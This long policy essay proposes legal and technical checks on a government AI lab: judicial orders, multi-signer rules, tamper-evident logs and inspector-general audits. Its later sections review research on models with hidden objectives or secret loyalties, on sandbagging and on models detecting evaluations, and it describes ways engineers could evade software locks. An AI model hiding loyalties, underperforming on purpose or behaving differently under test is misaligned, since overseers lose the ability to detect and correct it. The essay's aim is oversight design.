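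Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, but the court's March approval lets collection continue until March 17, 2027. Democratic support for renewal had collapsed when Trump made the housing official Bill Pulte acting director of national intelligence. Sledge (2026) reported in November that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees were again pushing for renewal, in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*.

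Some supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrives in January. Representative Jim Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, expects a "very different 702" if they wait, according to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). Privacy groups oppose using the defence bill and want a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages. Congress had not settled either question by late November.

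An AI lab's statute should require a judge's order for each search about an American, and it should define a search by what the system does with the data. Otherwise an engineer could avoid the requirement by calling the same operation filtering, ranking or summarising.

### A version for an AI lab

Three uses of the lab seem dangerous enough to need a judge's order: searching government or purchased records for information about an identifiable American, merging the databases of different agencies, and using personal data to tailor messages meant to persuade people in the United States. A search would need a separate order for each person, and the other two uses would need one for each project, which the court would review every year. Designing drugs or forecasting the weather would not need an order.

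A named official would swear to the application and include the exact instructions for the system. For a search, the official would state the suspected offence, the facts supporting the suspicion, any facts against it, and which records the system would open. The official would also have to explain how the target came to the government's attention, disclose any contact with the White House about it, and say whether the target was a candidate, an elected official or a journalist. An engineer who had only a list of sixty names from the chief of staff would have few facts to support an application.

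A president might still ignore the court. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, George W. Bush authorised a secret programme, Stellarwind, that collected communications without orders from the surveillance court. The National Security Agency could do this because its equipment worked whether or not a judge had approved the collection.

An AI lab's database software could be built to enforce judges' orders. When a judge granted an order, a court clerk would issue a digitally signed file listing the approved names, databases and expiry date, and the software would reject any query that didn't match a valid file. The court would hold the signing key, so neither the director nor a White House aide could forge a file. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests a complementary measure, in which software would flag suspicious AI behaviour to a body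 such as the surveillance court.

An engineer with enough access could defeat this lock by removing the code that checks for the judge's signature, or by copying the records to another computer. An aide could also bypass the lab's databases by buying location data from a broker. Having a separate agency hold the records and run the lock would help, because the aide would then need accomplices in two places.

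The lab would also need an emergency exception. Under current law, the attorney general can start an emergency wiretap at once and apply to the court within seven days. An AI system could search the records of thousands of people in that time. The lab's exception could be limited to threats to life, a few named people and 24 hours, and the software could alert a judge as soon as anyone used it. The exception could allow searches of phone locations, which help to find a kidnapping victim, but not old tax returns, which seldom do. If the judge later refused the order, the lab would have to delete the results. An aide who had seen them would still remember them, so the limits on who and what the exception covers matter more than the deletion.

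### Objections

Article III of the Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies", and an application with no opposing party seems to be neither. But judges have long issued warrants after hearing only one side, and a federal appeals court rejected this objection to the surveillance court in *United States v. Cavanagh* (1987), in an opinion by future Justice Anthony Kennedy. Approving a search of a senator's records is much like issuing an ordinary warrant. Approving a database merger is less like it, although the surveillance court's annual review of Section 702 is a partial precedent. Approving a messaging campaign is the hardest to defend, so Congress should also ban partisan campaigns in case the courts strike down the approval requirement for messaging.

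A president might instead object that the court interferes with the commander-in-chief. The same objection was one of the main problems with an earlier proposal for a court to approve drone strikes on suspected terrorists. Senator Angus King raised the idea at a confirmation hearing in February 2013, HuffPost reported, and supporters hoped that a court would give the secret strikes more legitimacy. The next month Jeh Johnson, who had reviewed proposed targets as the Pentagon's top lawyer, said in a speech, *A “Drone Court”* (2013), that the idea deserved serious consideration. But Time reported that he doubted whether it was constitutional and whether judges could rule on situations that change so quickly. Congress never created the court.

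Neither doubt is a strong objection to requiring approval for a search of Americans' tax returns, which is not a military operation and can usually wait a week. In *United States v. United States District Court* (1972), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the Nixon administration's claim that it could wiretap domestic groups without a judge's approval. But the justices did not decide whether foreign intelligence requires such approval, and in 2002 the surveillance court's appeals court assumed that the president has some power in that area that Congress can't take away. The lab's statute should therefore exempt battlefield uses and surveillance of foreigners abroad, but require approval for any search of an American's records, even if officials call it counterintelligence.

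Johnson's other worry does apply to an AI lab. He warned against expecting a court to add much credibility, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If a secret court approved a search of the president's rivals, many people would lose some trust in the court without becoming more confident in the search.

Judges are generally not engineers and would find some requests hard to understand. Still, the surveillance court has handled technical systems fairly well. In 2018 it found the FBI's rules for searching Section 702 data inadequate, and a higher court agreed that they broke the statute's record-keeping requirements, as Lawfare recounts. The surveillance court's 2026 ruling depended on what filtering software does. In each case, though, the judges relied on the government's description of the system, so the lab's court would need technical staff who could inspect the lab's systems directly.

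The number of applications is a more serious problem. If each of the FBI's 7,413 searches in 2025 had needed its own order, the surveillance court would have received about 29 times as many applications as it did. Each judge would have had almost three more to review every working day, on top of their regular cases. The actual increase would be smaller, because one order could cover repeated searches for the same person and officials would drop searches they couldn't justify. Congress could also add judges to the court.

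Intelligence agencies object that warrants slow investigations and stop analysts from following hunches. The agencies would lose some real leads. That loss seems worth accepting for a system that can read everything the government holds on a person, because a hunch is also the easiest excuse for searching a rival's records.

Judges could use AI to review the applications faster. They should not use the lab's own model, because any hidden loyalty in it would also corrupt the court's review.

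### Which misuses would reach a judge

Pre-approval works best against the search of sixty opponents' records. The system would not open the records without an order, and a judge who saw sixty names and no suspected offence would refuse to issue one. An official might get around this by submitting one name at a time over several months, each with a plausible allegation of mortgage fraud. Congress could make that harder by requiring each office to send all its requests to the same judge and to list the earlier ones in each application.

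The party campaign would also need a judge's order because it uses government data to tailor its messages. The political director might describe the messages as public information, but the judge would read samples and see that they were going only to thirty closely contested districts. The requirement would not apply if the director's team used only public data.

The neutral-looking audit rule would probably not need a judge's approval, because it names nobody. If the aide had to merge tax records with data on political donations to learn which organisations oppose the president, that merger would require an order. But a model that had read those organisations' public statements could probably identify them without the merged data.

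Nobody would ask a judge to approve the private trade, because the lab would be making the forecasts anyway and the aide would only be reading them early.

A judge would not learn of the model's hidden loyalty either. Congress could require a court order before anyone changed how the lab trains its models, but engineers who meant to deceive the lab's testers would describe the change to the judge as routine. Once agencies relied on the model, they might also use it to draft their applications to the court, and it could omit facts that favored the target.

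## Requiring several officials to agree

A concurrence requirement names several officials who must all agree before anyone uses a power, so an improper order needs several accomplices instead of one. For example, the lab's director, its head of security and the attorney general might all have to sign before the lab could change the model's training goals. The requirement relies on people who would know about an order to train a hidden loyalty into the model, such as those who run the training, whereas a judge would probably never hear of it.

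### Four rules with similar names

A two-person rule requires two people to carry out an act, so that the second can catch mistakes and stop a rogue colleague. In January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency pushed the wrong button and sent more than a million people a false warning of a missile attack. The agency then decided that two people must send any future alert, as Negin (2018) recounts in *Should the President Have Sole Authority to Launch a Nuclear Attack*.

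A concurrence requirement governs the decision itself. Each named official may refuse, and a single refusal blocks the act.

A board decides by vote, so one member usually can't block it. Its quorum is the number of members who must take part, and a supermajority rule requires more than a bare majority to agree.

A multi-key lock enforces any of these rules with technology. The cryptographer Adi Shamir showed in 1979 how to split a digital key among several people. If any two of them should be able to open the lock, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each person receives a different point elsewhere on the line. Two points determine the line and reveal the key, but one point is compatible with every possible key. To require three people, the line is replaced with a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

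### Nobody can veto a nuclear launch

The two-person rule for American nuclear weapons is the best-known of these arrangements, but it does not limit the president. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires at least two specially vetted people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice a wrong or unauthorized step. Many weapons also have a lock, called a permissive action link, that prevents arming until someone enters a code.

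These measures guard against a launch that the president has not ordered. When the president does order one, the process works roughly as follows, according to Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*:

1. The president confers with advisers over a secure line. Key advisers have often missed such calls, both in exercises and in real alerts.
2. The president chooses an option. The Pentagon's war room asks for a code from a card that the president carries, to confirm who is speaking.
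3. The war room sends the launch crews a message shorter than a tweet. It gives the war plan, the starting time, a code that unlocks the weapons and another code for the crews to compare with one in their safe.
4. If the codes match, the crews launch. As many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order.

The defense secretary can offer advice but does not confirm the order. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule it. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the research service thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and a revised order than to a refusal. Former Pentagon official Brian McKeon said that if a commander still resisted, "you either get a new secretary of defense or get a new commander" (Common Dreams, 2017).

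In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told the joint chiefs to route any emergency order from Nixon through him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How to Limit the President's Single-handed Authority to Order the Use* (2020) points out that Schlesinger had no legal authority to intervene.

If an AI lab copied only the two-person rule, two engineers would handle the order with the list of sixty opponents. They could check that the order came from the White House, but the rule would give them no right to refuse it.

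### The Betts and Waxman proposal

Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations observes that past nuclear reforms mostly aimed to stop rogue commanders and accidents, while current proposals try to prevent an unwise first strike. In one of the best-known proposals, *Safeguarding Nuclear Launch Procedures* (2017), the political scientist Richard Betts and the law professor Matthew Waxman suggested requiring two certifications for any order to use nuclear weapons first. The defense secretary would certify that the order came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Betts and Waxman developed the idea in *The President and the Bomb* (2018).

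The certificates would not be needed if the United States were already under attack, and neither official would have to certify that the strike was wise. Betts and Waxman wanted to prevent a rash launch, but they also worried that officers might disobey a proper order because it seemed irrational. Officers would have a clear legal reason to refuse an order that lacked a certificate, and less reason to hesitate if it had both. The certificates would also protect against false orders sent by hackers.

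The political scientist Rachel Whitlark objects that extra steps take time and could weaken deterrence, because enemies may doubt American threats if they think an official might delay a launch. In *Should Presidential Command Over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations*, Whitlark (2019) adds that the certificates may be redundant, since military lawyers already vet war plans. She would rather have the two officials consult Congress in peacetime. The exemption for an enemy attack partly answers the objection about time. According to War on the Rocks, many other nuclear states also give a civilian defence chief or the head of the military staff an important role, though the details are often unclear.

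The deterrence objection matters little for most uses of an AI lab, because deterring an enemy doesn't depend on how quickly the government can read a senator's tax return. Other objections apply more to an AI lab. Blair considered the proposal one of the strongest of its kind, but warned that the attorney general's certificate could become a rubber stamp unless lawyers settled firm guidelines in advance. At an AI lab, the attorney general would also have a conflict of interest. For example, if the lab searched for crimes by the president's opponents, the Justice Department would receive the results.

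The most serious objection is that the president can fire both officials. The physicist Lisbeth Gronlund and two colleagues therefore proposed requiring the agreement of the vice president and the speaker of the House instead. Gronlund sent Trump the proposal in a memo, *Modify the US Policy of Sole Authority to Launch Nuclear Weapons* (2025), three days before his second inauguration. Either the vice president or the speaker could veto a nuclear launch, but the president could decide alone if nobody could reach them.

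That default would be dangerous at an AI lab, because an aide could make the request at three in the morning and report that nobody had answered. Except in narrow emergencies, a missing signature should count as a refusal.

### Matching the rule to the task

Forethought recommends multi-party authorization as one possible limit on autonomous weapons. It also recommends a board representing several interests for any AI project that the government controls. It wants someone to draft the plan for such a project soon, because officials would probably create the project during a crisis and use whatever template already existed.

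Two engineers must be involved in any change to the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. One would propose each change to the training data, code or goals, and another from a separate team would review it. The reviewer must understand the change well enough to spot problems, which is difficult when AI writes most of the code. Like the judges, the reviewer should therefore get help from an AI system other than the lab's own.

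Senior officials could not usefully sign every such change, but they could sign at a few important points, such as when the lab sets the training goals, starts a large training run or releases a model to other agencies. A multi-key lock could then prevent each agency's computers from loading a model unless the required officials had signed its digital fingerprint. The lock would stop someone from swapping in a different model after approval, but the signers could still approve a corrupted model that had passed every test.

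Lifting a restriction, such as a ban on writing campaign messages, would happen less often and involve more judgement, so a board with a supermajority rule suits it best. Most federal commissions give the president's party a bare majority, so a supermajority rule would require at least one vote from the other party, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The political director who wanted messages for thirty close districts would then need that vote.

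The statute must base the number of votes required on all the seats on the board, including empty ones. Suppose it requires four votes from a board of five, of whom three belong to the president's party. Firing the two opponents leaves three possible votes, one too few. If the rule instead required four-fifths of the members in office, the remaining three could meet the requirement by voting together. The Federal Trade Commission bases its quorum on the members in office, so it could keep working after Trump fired its last two Democrats.

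A quorum rule can also give the Senate some leverage, because senators can leave a board unable to act by declining to confirm new members. But if a board's job were to investigate the lab, a quorum rule would let a president block investigations by firing members. After Trump fired Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board lacked a quorum for most of the year and could not decide cases. Congress should require a quorum to approve dangerous uses of the lab but let even one remaining member order an investigation.

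The most sensitive uses of the model on data about Americans would already need a judge's order. The lab would also handle routine searches, about 30 every working day at the FBI's 2025 rate, which is too many for a cabinet secretary to read. Instead, an investigator and a reviewer from a different agency could each hold one of the two keys needed to run a search. The same two-person requirement would help guard against the audit rule that only looks neutral, because the aide could not compare the likely targets of ten thousand rules without a second person in the session. The requirement could also cover opening a market-moving forecast before its release date, so the presidential aide would need a partner to trade on it privately.

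### When the president can replace a signer

Suppose, for illustration, that each official would sign an improper order with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If the president can't replace anyone, the chance that three officials all sign is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. Requiring three signatures instead of one therefore makes the order 25 times less likely to succeed.

If the president can fire anyone who refuses and immediately appoint a successor, who also signs with probability 0.2, the president must try an average of 1 ÷ 0.2 = 5 people to fill a seat with someone who signs. Only the last one signs, so one seat takes an average of 4 dismissals and three seats take 12. The chance that a seat still has no one willing to sign after *n* people is 0.8 to the power *n*, which is about 11% after ten people and 1% after twenty. This chance approaches zero as *n* grows, so a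 president with unlimited time and no fear of the consequences eventually gets all the signatures.

A president would also choose replacements more carefully than this assumes. If each replacement had a 0.8 probability of signing, the average number of dismissals would fall from 12 to 3.

The 0.8% figure is too optimistic when one president has appointed all three officials, because they are not independent of each other. They may share a party, a view of the president's powers and a fear of the same consequences. In an extreme case, one president in five appoints only people who would sign anything, and the other four appoint only people who would refuse. Each official still signs 20% of the time on average, but all three also sign together 20% of the time, so requiring three signatures gives no more protection than requiring one.

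Congress could reduce this problem by having different institutions choose the signers. The Constitution allows Congress to let courts appoint inferior officers, so judges could choose one signer. The Congressional Research Service explains that *Slaughter* left it unclear whether the president could fire that person directly.

### Making a refusal last

The statute could make signers harder to replace by requiring the Senate to confirm each one, barring acting officials from signing, imposing a waiting period on new signers, and requiring the president to announce each dismissal publicly.

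Senate confirmation does little without the ban on acting officials. Nixon found someone to fire the Watergate prosecutor the same evening two others refused, and a president who could appoint acting signers could fire and replace 12 signers in a week. The ban should also cover deputies and other stand-ins. Betts and Waxman would let a "designee" sign for either official, which would create a loophole at an AI lab.

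Suppose, again for illustration, that each confirmation takes three months, each new signer still agrees with probability 0.2, and the president seeks compliant officials for all three seats at once. The chance that all three have signed is 0.8% at the start, 4.7% after three months, 30% after a year and 93% after four years. The delay would probably block the party campaign, which begins only eight weeks before the election. It would help much less against a hidden loyalty, because a president could install compliant officials early in a term and order the training later.

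A friendly Senate might confirm a loyalist in days. But under a rule that a new signer's approval doesn't count for the first 60 days, a loyalist who took office during the eight-week campaign could not give valid approval until it was over. The rule would not stop a president who replaced the officials in the spring, although reporters and senators would then have months to ask why.

Public notice of each dismissal can change the final outcome in the calculation by giving the president a reason to stop, while delay alone doesn't, because the president can keep trying. Suppose each appointee has a 20% chance of signing, and each dismissal has a 10% chance of causing a scandal that forces the president to give up. The chance of filling one seat with someone who signs then falls from certainty to 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 71%, and the chance of filling three falls to about 36%. Because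 presidents fire people for many ordinary reasons, the notice should name the order that the official refused to sign, or Congress should at least receive a classified version that does.

These measures work best against a president who picks successors carelessly or fears bad publicity. They would do little against a president who had appointed three loyalists at the outset, because that president would never need to dismiss anyone.

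### Hamilton's warning and the early boards

A president might argue that Congress can't require these signatures at all. In *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court quoted Hamilton's warning in *Federalist* 70 about an executive who is "subject in whole or in part to the control and co-operation of others". Most state governors in Hamilton's time could act only with the consent of a council. The framers rejected that model, and a president who needs three signatures to use an AI lab is in a similar position to those governors.

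Charles Pinckney raised a practical objection at the Constitutional Convention. He said that an able council would thwart a president, while a president with a weak one would "shelter himself under their sanction". Three weak officials could make an improper search look respectable in the same way. Requiring each signer to give written reasons would make it harder for them to blame one another.

Congress has given powers to boards since its earliest years. In 1790 it created the Sinking Fund Commission to buy back federal debt. The members were the vice president, the chief justice, the secretaries of state and the Treasury, and the attorney general. Any three could order a purchase with the president's approval, so George Washington could not use this power unless three of them agreed.

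Roberts discussed the commission in *Slaughter* because the dissent had cited it as an early example of independence. He answered that Washington could have fired the cabinet members and could have removed the vice president and the chief justice from the commission, though not from their main jobs. He did not object to requiring several members to agree. The Federal Trade Commission also still acts by vote.

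The Supreme Court quoted Hamilton to explain why presidents must be able to fire their deputies, which is a separate question from whether Congress can require several deputies to act together. Requiring several officials to agree would therefore probably be constitutional if the president can fire all of them and the power comes from a statute, as with a search of tax records. The legal case for the requirement would be much weaker for a military operation, where the president could rely on the commander-in-chief power. Congress would improve its chances by giving the power to a board from the start, because a statute that gave it to the president and then required other people's consent would look more like the councils that Hamilton criticised.

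The same reasoning is a problem for Gronlund's choice of signers. By Roberts's account of the early commission, a president could probably remove the vice president from an AI lab's board. The speaker would be an even riskier choice, because in 1991 the Court struck down a board of nine members of Congress that could veto decisions about Washington's airports.

A president might also argue that the 60-day wait indirectly limits firing. Supporters of the rule could reply that the president could still fire any signer immediately, and only the lab's use of the power would have to wait. That reply is reasonable, but no court has tested it on a rule like this one.

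### What the extra signatures cost

Requiring several officials to agree blocks good orders as well as bad ones. If each of three officials would sign 95% of proper orders, all three would sign about 86%, blocking roughly one in seven. Some officials would refuse out of honest disagreement or excessive caution, and others to bargain for something unrelated. The Congressional Research Service warns that quorum and supermajority rules could slow an agency or leave it unable to act.

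Delaying a search of old tax records or a new set of training goals by several days would do little harm. A delay could do great harm if hackers had found a way around the model's safeguards and engineers needed to repair them that night. The statute could let two engineers make an emergency repair that expires after a few days unless the senior officials approve it. Emergency repairs should be limited to adding restrictions, so that nobody could use one to unlock the model for a campaign.

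Any one signer should be able to halt a training run or withdraw a model, but resuming the run or restoring the model should require every signer's approval. An official loyal to the president might abuse this power by withdrawing a model that investigators are using in a fraud case against one of the president's donors, so a halt or withdrawal should lapse after a few days unless a second official supports it.

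## Inspectors general who can audit an AI lab

Officials can refuse to sign an order only if it reaches them. To find an order that bypassed them, someone has to examine what the lab did. At most federal agencies, that is the job of an inspector general, who audits and investigates the agency from inside and reports to both its head and Congress.

### The office Congress designed

The Inspector General Act of 1978 governs most federal inspectors general. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026) counts 70 of them. The president appoints about half, including those at the cabinet departments, with the Senate's consent. Agency heads appoint the rest. Both must ignore party and look for ability in certain fields, which include accounting, law and investigations but not computer science.

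An inspector general's most useful power is access to the agency's records. The U.S. Code lets an inspector general see any record available to the agency that relates to its programmes, unless another statute expressly limits inspectors general's access. At an AI lab this would probably cover the usage logs, the training data and the model itself. An inspector general can also subpoena outsiders, such as a broker that sold location data to the lab, but not federal agencies. If the lab withholds its logs, the inspector general must report the refusal to the head of the agency. At a stand-alone lab, the head is the director, who may have ordered the refusal.

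Inspectors general report on their work every six months. For a serious abuse, they can write a "seven-day letter", which the agency's head must pass on to Congress unaltered within seven days. They can also recommend changes and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors, and many have agents who can make arrests. But they cannot order an agency to stop anything, so if the lab were sending out campaign messages, it could continue even after its inspector general reported them to Congress.

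Most inspectors general cover a single agency, and the White House has none. The lab's inspector general could read what a presidential aide typed into the lab's system but might have no right to see the aide's emails about it. A lab that served the whole government would need a special inspector general whose authority extends across agencies. Congress has occasionally created such positions, as it did for the reconstruction of Afghanistan.

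Some agency heads can block an inquiry. Federal law lets the defence secretary stop an audit that requires information about operational plans, intelligence, counterintelligence or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security. The inspector general must tell Congress within 30 days, and the secretary then has another 30 days to give reasons. The Congressional Research Service (2008) listed six agencies whose heads had such a power, including the Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security departments.

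The energy secretary, who oversees the national laboratories, has a narrower power to withhold certain nuclear and intelligence material, according to the U.S. Code's *Additional Provisions with Respect to the Department of Energy*. An AI lab would therefore probably be easier for an inspector general to audit in the Energy Department than in the Defense Department. Wherever Congress puts the lab, the statute could bar any official from blocking an audit of searches of Americans' records.

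### What happened to the design

In his first term, Trump fired inspectors general and gave no reason beyond a loss of confidence. A 2008 law already required presidents to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing an inspector general. Congress responded to the firings in 2022 by also requiring "detailed and case-specific reasons". On January 24, 2025, four days into his second term, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the notice or the reasons. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, they were told in a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and their agencies then cut off their access to computers and buildings.

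Eight of the fired inspectors general sued. In September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes called the violation "obvious" but refused to reinstate them. Law&Crime's *Federal judge says it's 'obvious' Trump broke the law* quotes her reasoning that losing 30 days of work is not irreparable harm, which plaintiffs must show to get such an order, and that Trump could lawfully fire them again after giving notice and reasons. A president who skips the notice therefore risks little more than a claim for back pay. Reyes put that claim on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare requests for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

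In *Storch et al. v. Hegseth et al. Amicus Brief*, Soskin (2025), a former inspector general of the Transportation Department, argued to Reyes that presidents may fire nearly all executive officials at will and that inspectors general fit none of the exceptions. *Slaughter* helps this position, though it did not concern a notice requirement, which restricts a president much less than removal protection does. Congress had considered requiring good cause for firing an inspector general, but after *Slaughter* it probably can't, at least for one who works in the executive branch and has agents who make arrests.

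The rules on replacements have worked better. When a post falls vacant, the inspector general's designated deputy takes over. The president can choose someone else only from experienced staff of inspectors general's offices, and only after notifying Congress. *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, a 2026 essay from Executive Functions, reports that the administration has mostly followed these rules, so career officials were running most of the vacant offices. It describes these officials as preferable to many of the eight Trump nominees the Senate had confirmed as inspectors general by then. One of the eight, T. March Bell of the health department, described the job as investigating "to support the initiatives of President Trump".

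Some inspectors general loyal to the president have still scrutinised his officials. Anthony D'Esposito, a former Republican congressman, aggressively investigated Trump's labor secretary. Joseph Cuffari, whom Trump appointed in his first term, told Congress in March 2026 that the Homeland Security department's leaders had "systematically obstructed" his office. At the Defense Department, leaders of both parties on a Senate committee requested a report from the acting inspector general, who completed it and strongly criticised the secretary. The confirmed inspector general who took over froze a proposed review of military strikes on suspected drug boats. *Executive Functions* concludes that inspectors general depend heavily on support from Congress.

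Inspectors general also keep their jobs only as long as the president tolerates them. In June 2025 Trump removed the Education Department's acting inspector general, René Rocque, less than two weeks after she told Congress that officials were denying her office documents and interviews, according to Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?*.

More than half of the inspector general posts that a president fills were vacant at the end of 2025, according to CREW's *Letter in opposition to the Restoring Integrity and Efficiency to Inspector General* (2026). In September 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found in *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act* that the vacancy at the Commerce Department had broken the legal time limit for acting officials. GAO reached the same finding about the Education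 Department. In early December three Senate committees took up six inspector general nominees in one week, before Democrats take control of the chamber in January, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026).

A federal council trains inspectors general and investigates complaints against them. The White House budget office decided to give it no money for fiscal 2026, although funds were available, according to CREW's *By leaving over 55% of presidentially appointed IG posts vacant*. The council survived and in 2026 elected a Trump appointee, Cheryl Mason, to lead it. Critics are now fighting a proposal to dismantle it, according to POGO's *Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt To Defang Watchdogs*.

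### What an auditor of an AI lab would need

An inspector general with full legal access to the lab's records could still lack audit capacity, meaning the records, equipment and people needed to check what the lab did with its models. The most important record is the usage log. Each entry should include the user's identity, the time, the exact instruction, the model version, the files the model opened and its answer.

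The lab must not be able to edit the log unnoticed. One established technique links the entries together:

1. For each new entry, the software computes a short digital fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint.
2. Every few minutes it sends the latest fingerprint to an outside body, such as a court clerk or GAO.
3. An auditor later recomputes the whole chain from the lab's log. If anyone has changed or deleted an old entry, the fingerprints from that point on no longer match the outside copies.

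This exposes changes to the log but not uses that the software never recorded. The auditor can look for those by comparing the log with how long the lab's chips ran. Suppose the chips ran for 240,000 chip-hours in a day and the log accounts for 235,000. Secretly training a large model would probably leave a daily gap at least that large for weeks. But a search of sixty people's records might need only a few chip-hours, too few to notice.

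The auditor also needs a copy of every model version, because the lab could otherwise delete one that had misbehaved. A foreign spy could steal these copies, so the lab could keep them in an on-site vault that opens only with keys from both the lab and the auditor. The vault should also hold the training data, the code and the written instructions for each training run. Finally, the auditor needs enough computing power to test the models without the lab's permission, and technical staff with security clearances.

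Staff may be the hardest part to get. Inspectors general mainly employ auditors and criminal investigators, and their offices are shrinking. By July 2026 the average cabinet department's office had over 19% fewer staff than in December 2024, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Oversight diminished*. Katz and Alms (2026), in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*, reported 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports than in 2020–2024. Congress can't solve this with money alone, because an administration can leave funded posts empty, as the Partnership's *Weakening the watchdogs* explains.

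GAO is better placed to audit an AI lab. It set up a science and technology team in 2019 with about 50 people and has since more than doubled it, though the team covers everything from vaccines to satellites. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models full-time, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. An auditor for a single lab might manage with fewer, but it would recruit from the same small pool as the lab. The statute should let the auditor match the lab's salaries and hire without White House approval.

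This access would be dangerous if the inspector general were loyal to the president. Congress has exempted inspectors general from the usual restrictions on comparing different agencies' databases, so a loyalist could use the lab's logs and computers to look for disloyal employees or the president's opponents. The lab should therefore log the inspector general's own queries, and a second auditor should review them.

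### What audits of models have found

Nobody can yet read a model's loyalties directly from its weights. Researchers have tested auditing methods by planting a secret in a model and asking others to find it.

Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in March 2025. Its researchers trained a model to score highly with reward models, the automated graders used in training, even where the graders had bad biases. The researchers invented 52 of these biases, including one in favor of chocolate in recipes. They also trained the model not to reveal its objective. Four teams who didn't know the objective had up to three days to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and search its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed.

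This is good evidence for giving an auditor the training data, but it comes from only four teams and one model. The planted aim also had nothing to do with politics, and the people who planted it wanted auditors to be able to find it, which engineers working for a president would not want.

In later experiments, AI agents did the auditing. In Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an agent investigating the same model identified the model's aim in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many attempts raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) widened the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalties to a country. The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the hidden behaviour into the model. Some tools that worked well alone did not help an agent that had to decide when to use them.

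In the UK AI Security Institute's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately performed below their real ability. A second team talked to the models, inspected their internals and trained them further, but could not reliably tell which ones were underperforming.

Models have also become better at noticing tests. In December 2026 the institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model that suspects a test may not behave differently in it, but if it suspects nearly every test, its good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves in actual use. The institute also found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so auditors have less reasoning to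 examine.

Complete usage logs would let the auditor study how the model answered real officials. For example, the auditor could take 1,000 real requests for legal advice, swap the names of the president's allies and opponents, and compare the new answers with the old ones. If the model gave allies more lenient advice, the answers would differ measurably. But if it favored allies only in rare situations, 1,000 ordinary requests might not reveal it.

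Audits can also raise false alarms. Suppose the lab produces 100 model versions, one of them disloyal, and an audit flags 60% of disloyal models and 5% of loyal ones. On average it will flag 0.6 disloyal models and about 5 loyal ones, so about one flag in nine will be right. The auditor would need to find the training instructions that led to a flag before accusing anyone, and a president could use earlier false alarms to dismiss a true one.

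### The party campaign and the hidden loyalty under audit

A capable auditor would see the party campaign almost at once. The log would show the political director's instructions, the government data the system used, and thousands of messages aimed at thirty close districts. Software could flag these on the first day. If the inspector general wrote a seven-day letter by the end of the first week, Congress would have it by the end of the second, six weeks before the election. The inspector general could also put a final report online, since most inspectors general must publish their audits within three days of finishing them. A rival candidate who read the report could go to court.

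That timetable holds only if the lab's director forwards the letter. If the lab belonged to the Defense Department, the secretary could call the messages a counterintelligence matter and block the audit. The inspector general would have 30 days to tell Congress and the secretary another 30 to explain, so the explanation could arrive after an eight-week campaign had ended. The president could also fire the inspector general on the day of the letter. The deputy would take over with the same evidence, and the firing might alert Congress, but the messages would continue in the meantime.

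The hidden loyalty would be harder to detect, but the auditor would have more time to find it. Training and testing the model could take months, during which the auditor could examine each change to the data and instructions. The strongest evidence would be an instruction to favour the president, or a batch of training examples with no legitimate purpose. If the auditor found the loyalty before the lab released the model, nobody outside the lab would have been harmed. If the training records revealed nothing, the auditor could still test the finished model, but those tests would be much less reliable.

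The auditor would then have to tell someone who was not involved. A seven-day letter would go first to the lab's director, who might have approved the training, and a criminal referral would go to the Justice Department, whose head the president can fire. The inspector general for the intelligence agencies must already report directly to the congressional intelligence committees when an inquiry focuses on certain senior officials. The lab's statute should apply the same rule to the director and anyone at the White House. It should also let the auditor warn every agency about to install the model.

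### Moving the auditor to Congress's side

A president can't fire the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office. The comptroller general serves a single 15-year term, and Congress can end it early only for cause. Just Security suggests moving inspectors general into the legislative branch on this model. For an AI lab, the main benefit is that an auditor who found a hidden loyalty in an AI system could keep investigating after reporting it, because the president couldn't fire them.

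An auditor moved to GAO would usually have to ask for an agency's files, which inspectors general can now open directly. It would also lose the power to make arrests and obtain search warrants, because *Bowsher v. Synar* bars officials whom Congress can remove from doing executive work. These losses matter less at a lab, where most of the evidence would be in logs and models.

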